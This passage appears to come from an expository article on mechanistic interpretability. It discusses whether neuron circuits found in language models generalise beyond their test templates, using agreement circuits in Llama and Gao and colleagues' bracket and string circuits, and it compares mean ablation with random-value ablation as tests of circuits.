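A common objection is that a circuit may explain how a model handles a particular set of prompts but not how it works in general. The agreement circuits in Llama are vulnerable to this objection because their test sentences use the same templates as the sentences used to select the neurons. The method also treats a neuron at the second token and the same neuron at the third token as different units, so a circuit cannot be transferred directly to a sentence with a different structure.

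Comparing paired prompts narrows the explanation further. A neuron that signals "a verb comes next" has the same activation after "The parent" and "The parents", so its attribution is zero. The circuit may explain why the model predicts "are" rather than "is", but not why it predicts a verb at all. Arora and colleagues also computed attributions without the second prompt and again found that neurons gave small circuits, though they used the same four templates. Gao and colleagues found the same weakness in methods that swap activations between paired prompts. When both prompts contained the same variable name, these methods left out the part of the circuit that copies the name.

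A stronger answer is to use a circuit to predict what the whole model will do on unfamiliar inputs. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits determines whether a list in Python should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Two kinds of input should therefore cause errors: an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment, which raises the average, and a very long list, which dilutes it. Both worked, and the second also worked on the full, unablated model. The circuit came from a narrow task, but it revealed a weakness that the original prompts had not tested.

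They also checked whether units keep their meaning outside the task. Across the full range of training text, one coordinate in the string-closing circuit was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it was unusually clean, and other units in their circuits had additional meanings.

Mean ablation is also a fairly lenient test, because holding a unit at its average removes variation that might otherwise disturb the circuit. If a unit is irrelevant, replacing its activation with a random value from ordinary text should also make no difference. In Gao and colleagues' early experiments, this test was much harder for circuits to pass than mean ablation.
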